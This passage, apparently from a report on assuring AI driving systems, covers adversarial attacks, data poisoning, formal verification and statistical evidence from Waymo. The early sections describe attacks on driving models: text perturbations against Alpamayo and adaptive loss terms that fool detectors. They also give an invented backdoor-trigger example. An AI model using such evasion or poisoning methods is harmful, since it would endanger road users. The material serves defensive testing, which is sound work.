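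In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked the text input of two NVIDIA driving models, Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which produce written reasoning along with a planned path. They scrambled words, changed capital letters and added wrong characters without changing what the instructions meant. In 50 simulated scenes, this pushed the cars measurably further off course in 72 per cent of runs for Alpamayo 1 and 48 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo 1 had only about three or four more collisions than without the attack, so the 72 per cent figure alone would overstate the danger, though three extra collisions in 50 short drives would be far too many on a real road. Clearly written malicious instructions had little effect on either model.

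### Why defences fail when attackers adapt

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector for their three attacks. It compares the overlapping views of three cameras and checks each set of images against the previous one. It made no mistakes on 4,450 test samples from a new route, but it had been trained on examples of the same three attacks, and the attacks were not designed to evade it. Two other methods, which look for anything unusual, detected the blur but could not reliably tell the other attacks from normal images. The researchers did not connect their detector to the driving models, so the tests don't show whether an alarm would come in time to prevent a crash.

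Defences with perfect scores against attackers who don't know about them have often been broken later. Morgulis and colleagues recount that an attack by Carlini and Wagner broke all the defences published before it. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine newer defences and found that seven worked mainly by disrupting the gradient. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value, a tiny change to the input usually doesn't affect the output. The calculated gradient is then zero, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow, but the harmful images still exist. An attacker can find them by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation during the search. Athalye and colleagues fully defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other. Some teams in the 2026 challenge used the same method to get past JPEG compression.

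Detectors have a similar weakness. If an attacker knows that a second model checks each image, the search can look for an image that fools both:

**total loss = loss of the driving model + c × loss of the detector**

The number c sets the detector's weight in the search. Sahu and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it very hard to produce sound or electromagnetic interference precise enough for this. Their argument is reasonable for blur and stripes, but it doesn't cover their third attack, which changes the digital image directly.

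An adequate test of a defence is therefore *adaptive*, meaning that the tester designs new attacks against the complete system with full knowledge of the defence. A few checks can reveal whether the attack itself is too weak:

- Many small steps should do at least as much damage as one large step.
- An attacker with the parameters should do at least as well as one without them.
- Accuracy should fall towards zero as ε becomes very large, since the attacker can then replace the whole image. If it doesn't, the search is broken.
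- At least one attack should work without gradients, in case the defence has disrupted them.

The tester also has to measure what the defence does to ordinary inputs. NutVLM, a defence that Peng and colleagues developed for driving models, sorts images into three groups: clean, patched, and with noise across the whole image. It then covers patches in grey, or adds corrective text to the instructions if it suspects noise. It sorted 72 per cent of driving images correctly. With patches on traffic signs, it raised the average score of the answers from 52.5 to 56.3. Against the strongest noise, the overall score rose by less than a point, and the score for answers about traffic lights fell from 59.0 to 54.8. The attacks in these comparisons targeted the driving models rather than NutVLM, so patches designed to evade its sorting might remove even these gains.

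Teymoorianfard and colleagues' defence corrects spelling and capital letters before the text reaches the model. In tests where the car did not move, it cut the success rate of attacks on the written reasoning from 84 to 43 per cent. They state that it does not address adaptive attacks.

### Poisoned training data

*Data poisoning* is tampering with the training data before the model is trained. In an invented example, a carmaker buys 20,000 street images, and someone at the supplier has tampered with 100 of them. Each of the 100 shows a pedestrian carrying a bag with a certain symbol, and the label for that pedestrian is missing. A detector trained on these images may learn to ignore anyone with the symbol. Researchers call this hidden rule a *backdoor* and the symbol its *trigger*. Peng and colleagues cite a demonstration, BadVLMDriver, in which physical triggers controlled a driving model's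 outputs.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor. The detector's score on clean images stays the same, because none of them contains the symbol. Projected gradient descent with a small ε will probably miss it too, because faint changes to an image can't produce a whole symbol. If the test images come from the same dishonest supplier, they may be labelled so that missing a pedestrian counts as correct.

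Testers have to examine the training data and its history as well as the model. They can check who supplied each batch and who could edit it, have a second company relabel a sample, and compare models trained with and without a suspect source. To test these checks, the carmaker can secretly plant a harmless trigger in a copy of the data and see if the testers find it. A company that builds on a downloaded model without its training data can't do any of this, which is a good reason to ask for the data and its history before choosing a model.

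### Are such attacks realistic?

Morgulis and colleagues note that some researchers had considered physical attacks infeasible, because a pattern that works in one photograph often fails when the angle or light changes. The sceptics still have good arguments. Researchers created most of the published attacks on driving models, and 28 of the 30 combinations failed on production cars. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can also steal the stop sign, which requires no knowledge of AI and misleads human drivers as well.

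Security testers reply that the past frequency of attacks is a poor guide to the future, because attackers can choose when to act. Unlike rain, attacks may well become more common once there is something to gain from exploiting a detector's weakness. Until recently, most cars had a driver who could ignore a wrong output. A stolen sign is easy to notice and affects only one junction. Morgulis and colleagues altered signs using only shades of grey, so that people might take the changes for wear or sun damage. If thousands of cars use the same model, a pattern that fools one of them may fool the others too.

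The case for testing is stronger than the case against it, but the sceptics are right that a high success rate on a research model is weak evidence of danger on the road. A sensible plan ranks attacks by the access, skill and money they need and by the harm they could do. A poster that could make a driverless car accelerate towards a crossing belongs near the top, even if nobody has tried it. Faint changes to the camera's digital signal belong lower down, because an intruder who can make them may also be able to send false commands to the brakes, which is a problem for the vehicle's cybersecurity. The order may be different for medical images, since a stored scan is often easier to alter than a camera signal inside a moving car.

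## Can robustness be proved mathematically?

Formal verification can prove that a model's output won't change, or will stay within bounds, for any input in a defined set. This mathematical guarantee is called *certified robustness*. A failed attack doesn't provide it, because other inputs in the set might still cause a failure. Researchers can now prove useful facts about small networks in seconds. For networks that read camera images, proofs are harder to find and usually cover only very small changes to particular pictures.

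A *verifier* is a program that tries to determine whether a trained network's output has a given property for every input in a given set. For a model that reads road signs, the set might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most 1 step in any pixel value, and the property might be that "stop" scores higher than every other label. The verifier reports that the property holds for the whole set, returns a counterexample (an input that breaks the property), or stops without an answer. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof is harder to check because it may involve millions of calculations inside the verifier.

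### A proof small enough to do by hand

Most verifiers work on networks built from a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. This invented network has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

**h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)**

**h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)**

**y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1**

Suppose y must be positive whenever x₁ is between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.5. Testing a few thousand points would suggest that y is always positive but could not prove it, because there are infinitely many points in those ranges.

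The simplest method is *interval arithmetic*, which calculates the smallest and largest possible value at each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, so h₁ does too. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The smallest h₁ and the largest h₂ give y ≥ 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, which leaves the question undecided. The bound is too pessimistic because those two values never occur together, since h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0.5 and h₂ is 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.7.

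A verifier can do better by keeping the formulas instead of just the ranges. Since x₁ − x₂ is never negative here, h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂. h₂ has a kink where x₁ + x₂ − 1 changes sign, but it stays on or below the line (x₁ + x₂ − 1)/2 + 0.1. Putting both into the formula for y gives y ≥ 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.5, which is smallest when both inputs are 0.5. The bound is now 0, so y can't be negative, but the verifier still hasn't shown that y is positive.

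The last step is to split the problem at the kink:

- If x₁ + x₂ − 1 is zero or less, h₂ is 0 and y = h₁ + 0.1, so y is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ + x₂ − 1 is zero or more, h₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 1. Then y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1 = 1.1 − 2x₂, which is also at least 0.1 because x₂ is at most 0.5.

Every allowed input falls into one of these cases, so y is always positive. The second case needs the formulas, because plain intervals would give −0.1 there. The bound is exact, since y equals 0.1 when both inputs are 0.5. If the requirement had been y > 0.2, that point would have been a counterexample.

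*Bound propagation* carries limits through a network layer by layer, and *branch and bound* splits the cases that remain undecided. Numalis's Saimple, the commercial tool that calculates a shape around all possible outputs, works on a similar principle to bound propagation. Splitting is difficult because a network with n ReLUs that could be either active or inactive has up to 2ⁿ cases. A good verifier is therefore designed to find tight bounds early and split as little as possible.

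### The collision-avoidance networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified the 45 ACAS Xu networks, the collision-avoidance prototypes on which CEA-List later ran its mirror test. The developers of ACAS Xu first used a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a problem for certified aircraft computers, whereas the networks needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

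With 300 ReLUs there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 units in a single layer between input and output. Reluplex delays splitting by starting with trial values that may break some of the network's rules. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the others. But they also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

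The Reluplex paper reports tests of ten properties. For example, Reluplex proved for all 42 networks tested that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, within certain ranges of distance and speed. It proved another property, about a distant, slower aircraft, for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on four others.

A third property failed on 35 of 36 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. Someone who understands aircraft therefore has to decide whether a counterexample shows a fault in the network or in the property.

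Verifiers have become much faster since then. Reluplex spent 50 hours on one of the ten properties for a single network. By 2025, three tools could settle all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of about two minutes each, though they also ran on better hardware.

### What the verification competitions found

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes an annual competition in which those tools took part. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. The organisers ran the other seven tools on rented computers of equal cost, with 16 sets of problems in the main part and nine more in an extended part. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, got nothing for an undecided problem, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that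 the best tool on each set got 100, for a maximum of 1,600 in the main part.

The organisers also scored the main part twice, because some counterexamples broke a property on one computer but narrowly failed to break it on another. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property when the organisers ran it again. The tolerant rule also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth.

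| Tool | Developed mainly at | Score, strict rule | Wrong answers, strict | Wrong answers, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois | 1,566.9 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1,430.2 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | CEA-List | 1,228.4 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | 987.2 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | 796.4 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | Stony Brook University | 740.3 | 0 | 0 |
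| SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 593.3 | 55 | 437 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main part of the competition, or 95 per cent. That share makes it look more capable than it is, because 1,080 of the problems concerned text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each.

The wrong answers are more worrying for a safety assessor than the undecided ones. One set contained 50 problems, each with a hidden counterexample, so any "proof" had to be false. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA 18, and both tools still earned points for them under the strict rule. SobolBox's errors are less surprising because it samples many inputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes this approach as unsound. On larger networks, NNV can also use a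 statistical method whose guarantees hold only with some probability. An assessor who reads "verified" in a report should therefore ask which method produced the answer.

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, as the winner's results show:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Problems settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
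| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| ResNet for 200 kinds of image | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

VGG16 is by far the largest network here, but in some of its problems only one pixel could change. Vision transformers, a newer design, use functions that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to enclose between straight lines. The people who set the transformer problems removed those that a simple method could settle, so the 125 proofs don't mean that 62.5 per cent of ordinary images would pass.

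The networks for aircraft parts came from Collins Aerospace, which wanted a realistic example from aviation. These networks read measurements from several sensors over time and estimate how much longer a part, such as a bearing, will last. Airlines could use these estimates to replace parts when they wear out instead of on fixed dates. Some of the properties limit how far the estimate may move when 2 to 16 of the readings change by 5 to 40 per cent. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift steadily, or to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs do.

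Six of the seven tools settled all 62 problems, proving the property in 39 and finding a counterexample in 23. The networks therefore violated more than a third of the properties, even though most of the tools solved 100 per cent of the problems. The counterexamples are useful to Collins because each is a specific set of readings that its engineers can examine.

The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, with 3,164 problems settled and one wrong answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 with no wrong answers. Two people at Stony Brook built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so writing a strong verifier evidently no longer takes years. Another new tool, Agate, gave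 955 wrong answers because of a last-minute bug in the part that writes out counterexamples.

### What provable image models give up

Developers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier to find, but this costs accuracy. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with some of the best methods available and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the model labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the three narrower networks, in per cent:

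| Test images | Largest change to any value (out of 255) | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2 | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1 | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |

The model trained to withstand changes of 8 steps classifies only 57 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while ordinary classifiers score well over 90 per cent. No carmaker would accept that loss of accuracy in a pedestrian detector in exchange for the guarantee.

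Low certified accuracy can also reflect the limits of the verifier. A wider version of the first network was more accurate (85.4 per cent) but had lower certified accuracy (60.3 per cent), and the verifier could not determine whether it was robust on 14.3 per cent of the images. If it is robust on most of those, the wider network is the more robust of the two, but nobody can yet show this.

### Randomised smoothing

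*Randomised smoothing* treats the model as a black box instead of following the calculation through every layer, so it works on networks far too large for branch and bound. The tester makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and runs the model on them all. The most common label becomes the answer. This procedure is in effect a new model, the *smoothed* model, and the guarantee applies to that model.

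Let σ (sigma) be the strength of the noise, measured as its standard deviation. Let p_A be the probability that the original model gives label A to a noisy copy, and p_B the highest probability of any other label. The smoothed model's answer then stays the same for every altered image within an L2 distance of less than

**R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]**

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 99 per cent it is 2.33 and for 1 per cent it is −2.33.

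The formula works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, moving the image by a distance r lowers A's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and raises B's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). A remains the most common answer until the two probabilities are equal, which happens when r reaches R.

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

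**R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58**

On the usual scale of 0 to 255, this is a distance of about 148. Turning one pixel from black to white is a distance of about 440, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over the 6.2 million values of a full camera frame, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.06 of a step on that scale per value. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, it covers a change of nearly 3 steps per value.

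The guarantee also depends on chance, because the tester has to estimate p_A from a sample. If 100 noisy copies all get label A, the tester can be 99.9 per cent confident that p_A is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.38 assuming all the remaining probability goes to B. If 1,000 copies all get label A, the lower limit rises to 0.993 and the radius to 0.62. In either case, there is up to a 0.1 per cent chance that an unlucky sample makes the certified radius too large.

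A product that relies on the guarantee must also use the smoothed model on the road. At SMIRK's minimum of ten images a second, 1,000 noisy copies of each would mean labelling 10,000 images a second. Using fewer copies would save time but make it less certain that the car reports the smoothed model's true answer. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but makes objects harder to recognise, which lowers the probabilities. The basic formula applies to a classifier that gives one label per image, so a detector that draws boxes needs a more complicated version.

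### The same recipe can give very different guarantees

Training starts from random numbers, and developers can repeat a run by fixing the *seed* that generates them. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested how much the seed matters. They trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with the same data and settings but different seeds, and stopped each one when it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy. They did the same for recognising frost in images of the surface of Mars, stopping at 84 per cent. They then gave α,β-CROWN up to five minutes to prove each network robust around each of 100 test images.

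The accuracy of the digit networks hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one perturbation size, the verifier certified 54.3 per cent of the images on average, but the standard deviation was 28.9 points, and the best and worst networks were about 83 points apart. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and between 4.9 and 11.8 points for certified robustness, depending on perturbation size.

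Le and Cao compared this with 11 papers that reported better certified robustness. The largest improvements ranged from 2 to just under 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Some of these improvements may therefore have come from lucky random seeds. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the ten networks had ordinary training, and methods designed to make proofs easier may give steadier results. The researchers also chose perturbations at which the verifier went from certifying most images to certifying few, where differences between networks are likely to be largest. They counted undecided images as failures, so some of the variation may come from the verifier.

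Certifying one network doesn't show that its training procedure will reliably produce robust networks. If a supplier retrains its detector with the same code and data but a new random seed, the old proofs no longer apply, and the new network may be provably robust on far fewer inputs. To support a claim about the procedure, a developer would need to certify networks trained with many seeds and report the spread of the results as well as the average.

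Le and Cao consider it unsound to train ten networks and ship the one with the most proofs, since this amounts to tuning the seed on the test data. Each proof is still valid for the chosen network, but the share of certified images may be lower on new images. To check this, they split their 100 images into two halves. For digits, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. For Mars frost, the correlation was as low as 0.31, though this could be partly due to chance because each half had only 50 images. Anyone who picks the best seed should therefore repeat the verification on images not used to choose it.

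### What a proof does not cover

Proofs about images usually cover only small changes to the photographs that the tester supplied. If a verifier certifies 1,000 photographs of pedestrians, the proof doesn't extend to the next one. Even the next frame from the same moving camera will normally differ from the certified frame by more than the proof allows. ACAS Xu doesn't have this problem, because its five inputs are meaningful quantities and one property can cover every encounter within given ranges of distance, angle and speed. Proof is therefore much more useful for a controller with a few inputs than for a camera.

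The property that matters most can't be stated mathematically. A carmaker would like to prove that its detector finds every pedestrian, but no formula defines the set of all images that contain one. A benchmark in the 2025 competition uses a cut-down version of YOLO, a common type of detector, and tests only whether at least one box still reports the same object when the pixel values change slightly. A proof of this wouldn't rule out false alarms elsewhere in the picture. Even with images of only 52 by 52 pixels, α,β-CROWN settled only 61 of the 72 problems. A full camera frame has about 770 times as many pixels.

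One way around this is to put a formula or a second network in front of the model. For fog, the verifier could treat density as its only input and try to prove that the detector keeps finding a given pedestrian at every density up to a limit. Another competition benchmark does something similar for a taxiing aircraft. A generator turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings into a camera image, and a controller steers by that image. In 2025 most of the tools settled all 60 problems in this benchmark. But such a proof covers only the images that the formula or generator can produce. Agnihotri and colleagues' synthetic fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, and a proof covering every density of synthetic fog wouldn't change that.

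The permitted changes can also be far smaller than those a product will meet. One benchmark tests whether a robot's vision model still recognises an object when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Ordinary vibration would move a car's camera much further.

Rounding can also make a proof unreliable. A proof usually treats numbers as exact, but a chip rounds them, and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Katz and colleagues checked for rounding errors but acknowledged that their checks didn't guarantee correct answers. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to expose such errors, on which 3 per cent of verifiers' verdicts were wrong. A simple precaution is to prove more than necessary. In the worked example, y is at least 0.1, so an error in the seventh decimal place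 can't make it negative, whereas a proof that y is just above zero might not hold on a real chip. A version of the network compressed to fit the chip needs its own proof. Researchers are working on verifiers that write out each proof so that a second program can check it, and the competition's organisers hope to require this eventually.

Proving that a network gives correct advice at one moment doesn't prove that two aircraft will stay apart, because each turn changes the network's next input. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, therefore checks networks together with the vehicle or machine they control, as Sasaki and colleagues explain in the 2026 report. A safety case for a controller needs this kind of result or some other protection around the network.

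AI can now write proofs about ordinary software too, but this is a different task, because people can read the code and specify what it should do. Such a proof could show that the program around a detector never crashes or corrupts an image, though it would not cover the detector itself.

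## How much testing is enough?

Detectors that read full camera frames are too large for useful proofs, so testers must run them on a sample of inputs and count the failures. If they find none, the detector may be very good, or the sample may be too small to include a failure. Testers can easily calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a result.

### The rule of three

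Suppose a model fails on an unknown share p of inputs, and a tester picks n inputs at random from those the model will meet in use. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester sets this chance to 5 per cent and solves for p:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, n trials without a failure would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded.

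A detector that finds the pedestrian in each of 1,000 rainy-night images might still miss 0.3 per cent of pedestrians on such nights. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 images without a miss. The tester would need about 470,000 images if the detector missed one pedestrian, and about 630,000 if it missed two. If the developers repair the model after a miss, the count starts again from zero.

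### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

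That is the minimum, and it applies only if nobody dies. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20 per cent. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

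The answer also depends on the confidence level, which is a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent for vehicle components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, but a car with the same death rate as human drivers would have an even chance of passing the test. A car somewhat worse than human drivers would pass almost as often.

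### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, the taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Zero deaths over that distance would put the upper bound on the death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the rate for human drivers.

But Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August. In two of them, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck an empty Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that this third collision happened in Dallas in August 2026, so it falls outside the mileage total. If the other two fall within it, the upper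 bound is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. The Waymo cars were not at fault, but the human rate also includes deaths in which a driver was blameless, so leaving these collisions out would bias the comparison. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistical conclusion about deaths.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo publishes these crash rates per million miles:

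| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Even the upper bound for Waymo, about 0.03 crashes per million miles, is a seventh of the human rate. A difference that large can't be due to chance, but it could be due to an unfair comparison.

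Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32 per cent of these go unreported to the police. It doesn't adjust the other two rows for under-reporting, which probably favours the human drivers.

The human comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data partly counter this objection. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90 per cent fewer than those from model years 2018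 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference. The study does not show how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers.

IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines*, though they had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. In about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024, they counted 64 crashes that met this test, which is 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, partly because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt.

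The results for smaller groups are much less certain. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62 per cent lower to 269 per cent higher. In Austin the overall rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes there. It has since driven 21 million miles in the city and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has not operated.

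### Why a software update weakens the evidence

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the test. Waymo's total combines many software releases, and a new one could be better or worse than earlier ones. The company replies that recent releases account for most of the miles, and that dividing the data would weaken the statistics. Researchers have similarly combined data from several manufacturers to evaluate emergency braking. Combining releases is reasonable for assessing whether Waymo's service has reduced injuries so far, but it doesn't show that next month's release will be safe.

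Suppose a new release drives 10 million miles without being in a serious-injury crash. The upper bound on its rate of such crashes is 0.3 per million miles, which is still above the human rate of 0.21. Even a release that never crashed would need about 14 million miles to show that it matches human drivers on serious injuries, and 275 million on deaths. Waymo therefore tests each release and makes a separate safety case for it before it goes on the road.

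Ignoring all the earlier miles would waste useful evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes how to count them in part, using the example of a car that has driven through a winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor must state some beliefs in advance, which in this example are 80 per cent confidence that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The method then considers every set of detailed assumptions that fits these beliefs, and reports the lowest confidence any of them would justify.

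In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provided about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. When the car had also completed 200 summer scenarios, the winter record raised the assessor's confidence from 84 to 90 per cent that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios. Further winter driving would have added little. The researchers kept the software fixed and left updates for future work. A retrained network would be harder to assess, since Le and Cao found that even the same training procedure can produce networks with very different robustness. An assessor would need a good reason to be 90 per cent confident that the retrained network is no worse than the old one.

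### A billion flight hours

For large airliners, the usual target is no more than one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years, and a design change could mean starting again.

Aviation therefore relies on process and architecture as well as tests. The process includes documented requirements, reviews and independent checks, with stricter assurance levels for systems whose failure would do more harm. Architecture can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, either of which can keep it safe, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can demonstrate one channel's failure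 rate with 300,000 hours of testing, which is feasible.

This calculation is very sensitive to shared causes of failure. If one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both channels, such as a mistake in a specification they share, the channels will fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times more often than the target allows.

### When two models fail together

Trained models often share causes of failure. Two suppliers may buy images from the same source, start from the same pretrained network and use labels with the same mistakes. In this invented example, a carmaker installs two pedestrian detectors, and the car brakes if either of them reports a person:

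| Invented example | Share of encounters | Missed by each detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at night | 2% | 40% | 16% |
| Everything else | 98% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |
| All encounters | 100% | 1.0% | 0.32% |

Both detectors miss the same pedestrian about 32 times in 10,000, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates predicts only one. The example assumes that their errors are independent within each row, so the difference arises only because both find the same conditions difficult. If they also tended to miss the same people on a rainy night, the joint miss rate would be higher still.

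For two models that each fail at rate p, the general formula is

**P(both fail) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)**

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their failures. With p = 1 per cent, a correlation of just 0.1 makes joint failures 11 times as common as independence would predict. In the table, ρ is about 0.31.

A tester should therefore run both models on the same inputs and count how often both fail. To show that this happens in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters, the tester needs about 30,000 encounters with no joint failure. Using different sensors can make the models' failures less correlated, since darkness affects a camera but not radar. Using a different model with the same camera may help less, since patches that Fernandez and colleagues designed for one driving model often fooled others.

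Test results can also be correlated, which makes the rule of three too optimistic. If a tester takes 3,000 images from 100 drives and finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate appears to be 0.1 per cent. But if the causes of failure, such as a dirty lens, usually last for a whole drive, there are effectively only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how far claims about reliability can depend on the assumption that tests are independent.

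### Getting more from each trial

A simulator can run far more trials than a fleet of cars, but most of them will be uneventful if it copies ordinary traffic. With *importance sampling*, the tester deliberately makes dangerous conditions more common and then corrects for this in the result. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. After N simulated scenarios drawn from q, the estimated failure rate is

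**(1/N) · Σᵢ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)**

where F is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p/q is the weight. A failure in a scenario that is 5,000 times as common in the test as on the road counts for only 1/5,000 of a failure.

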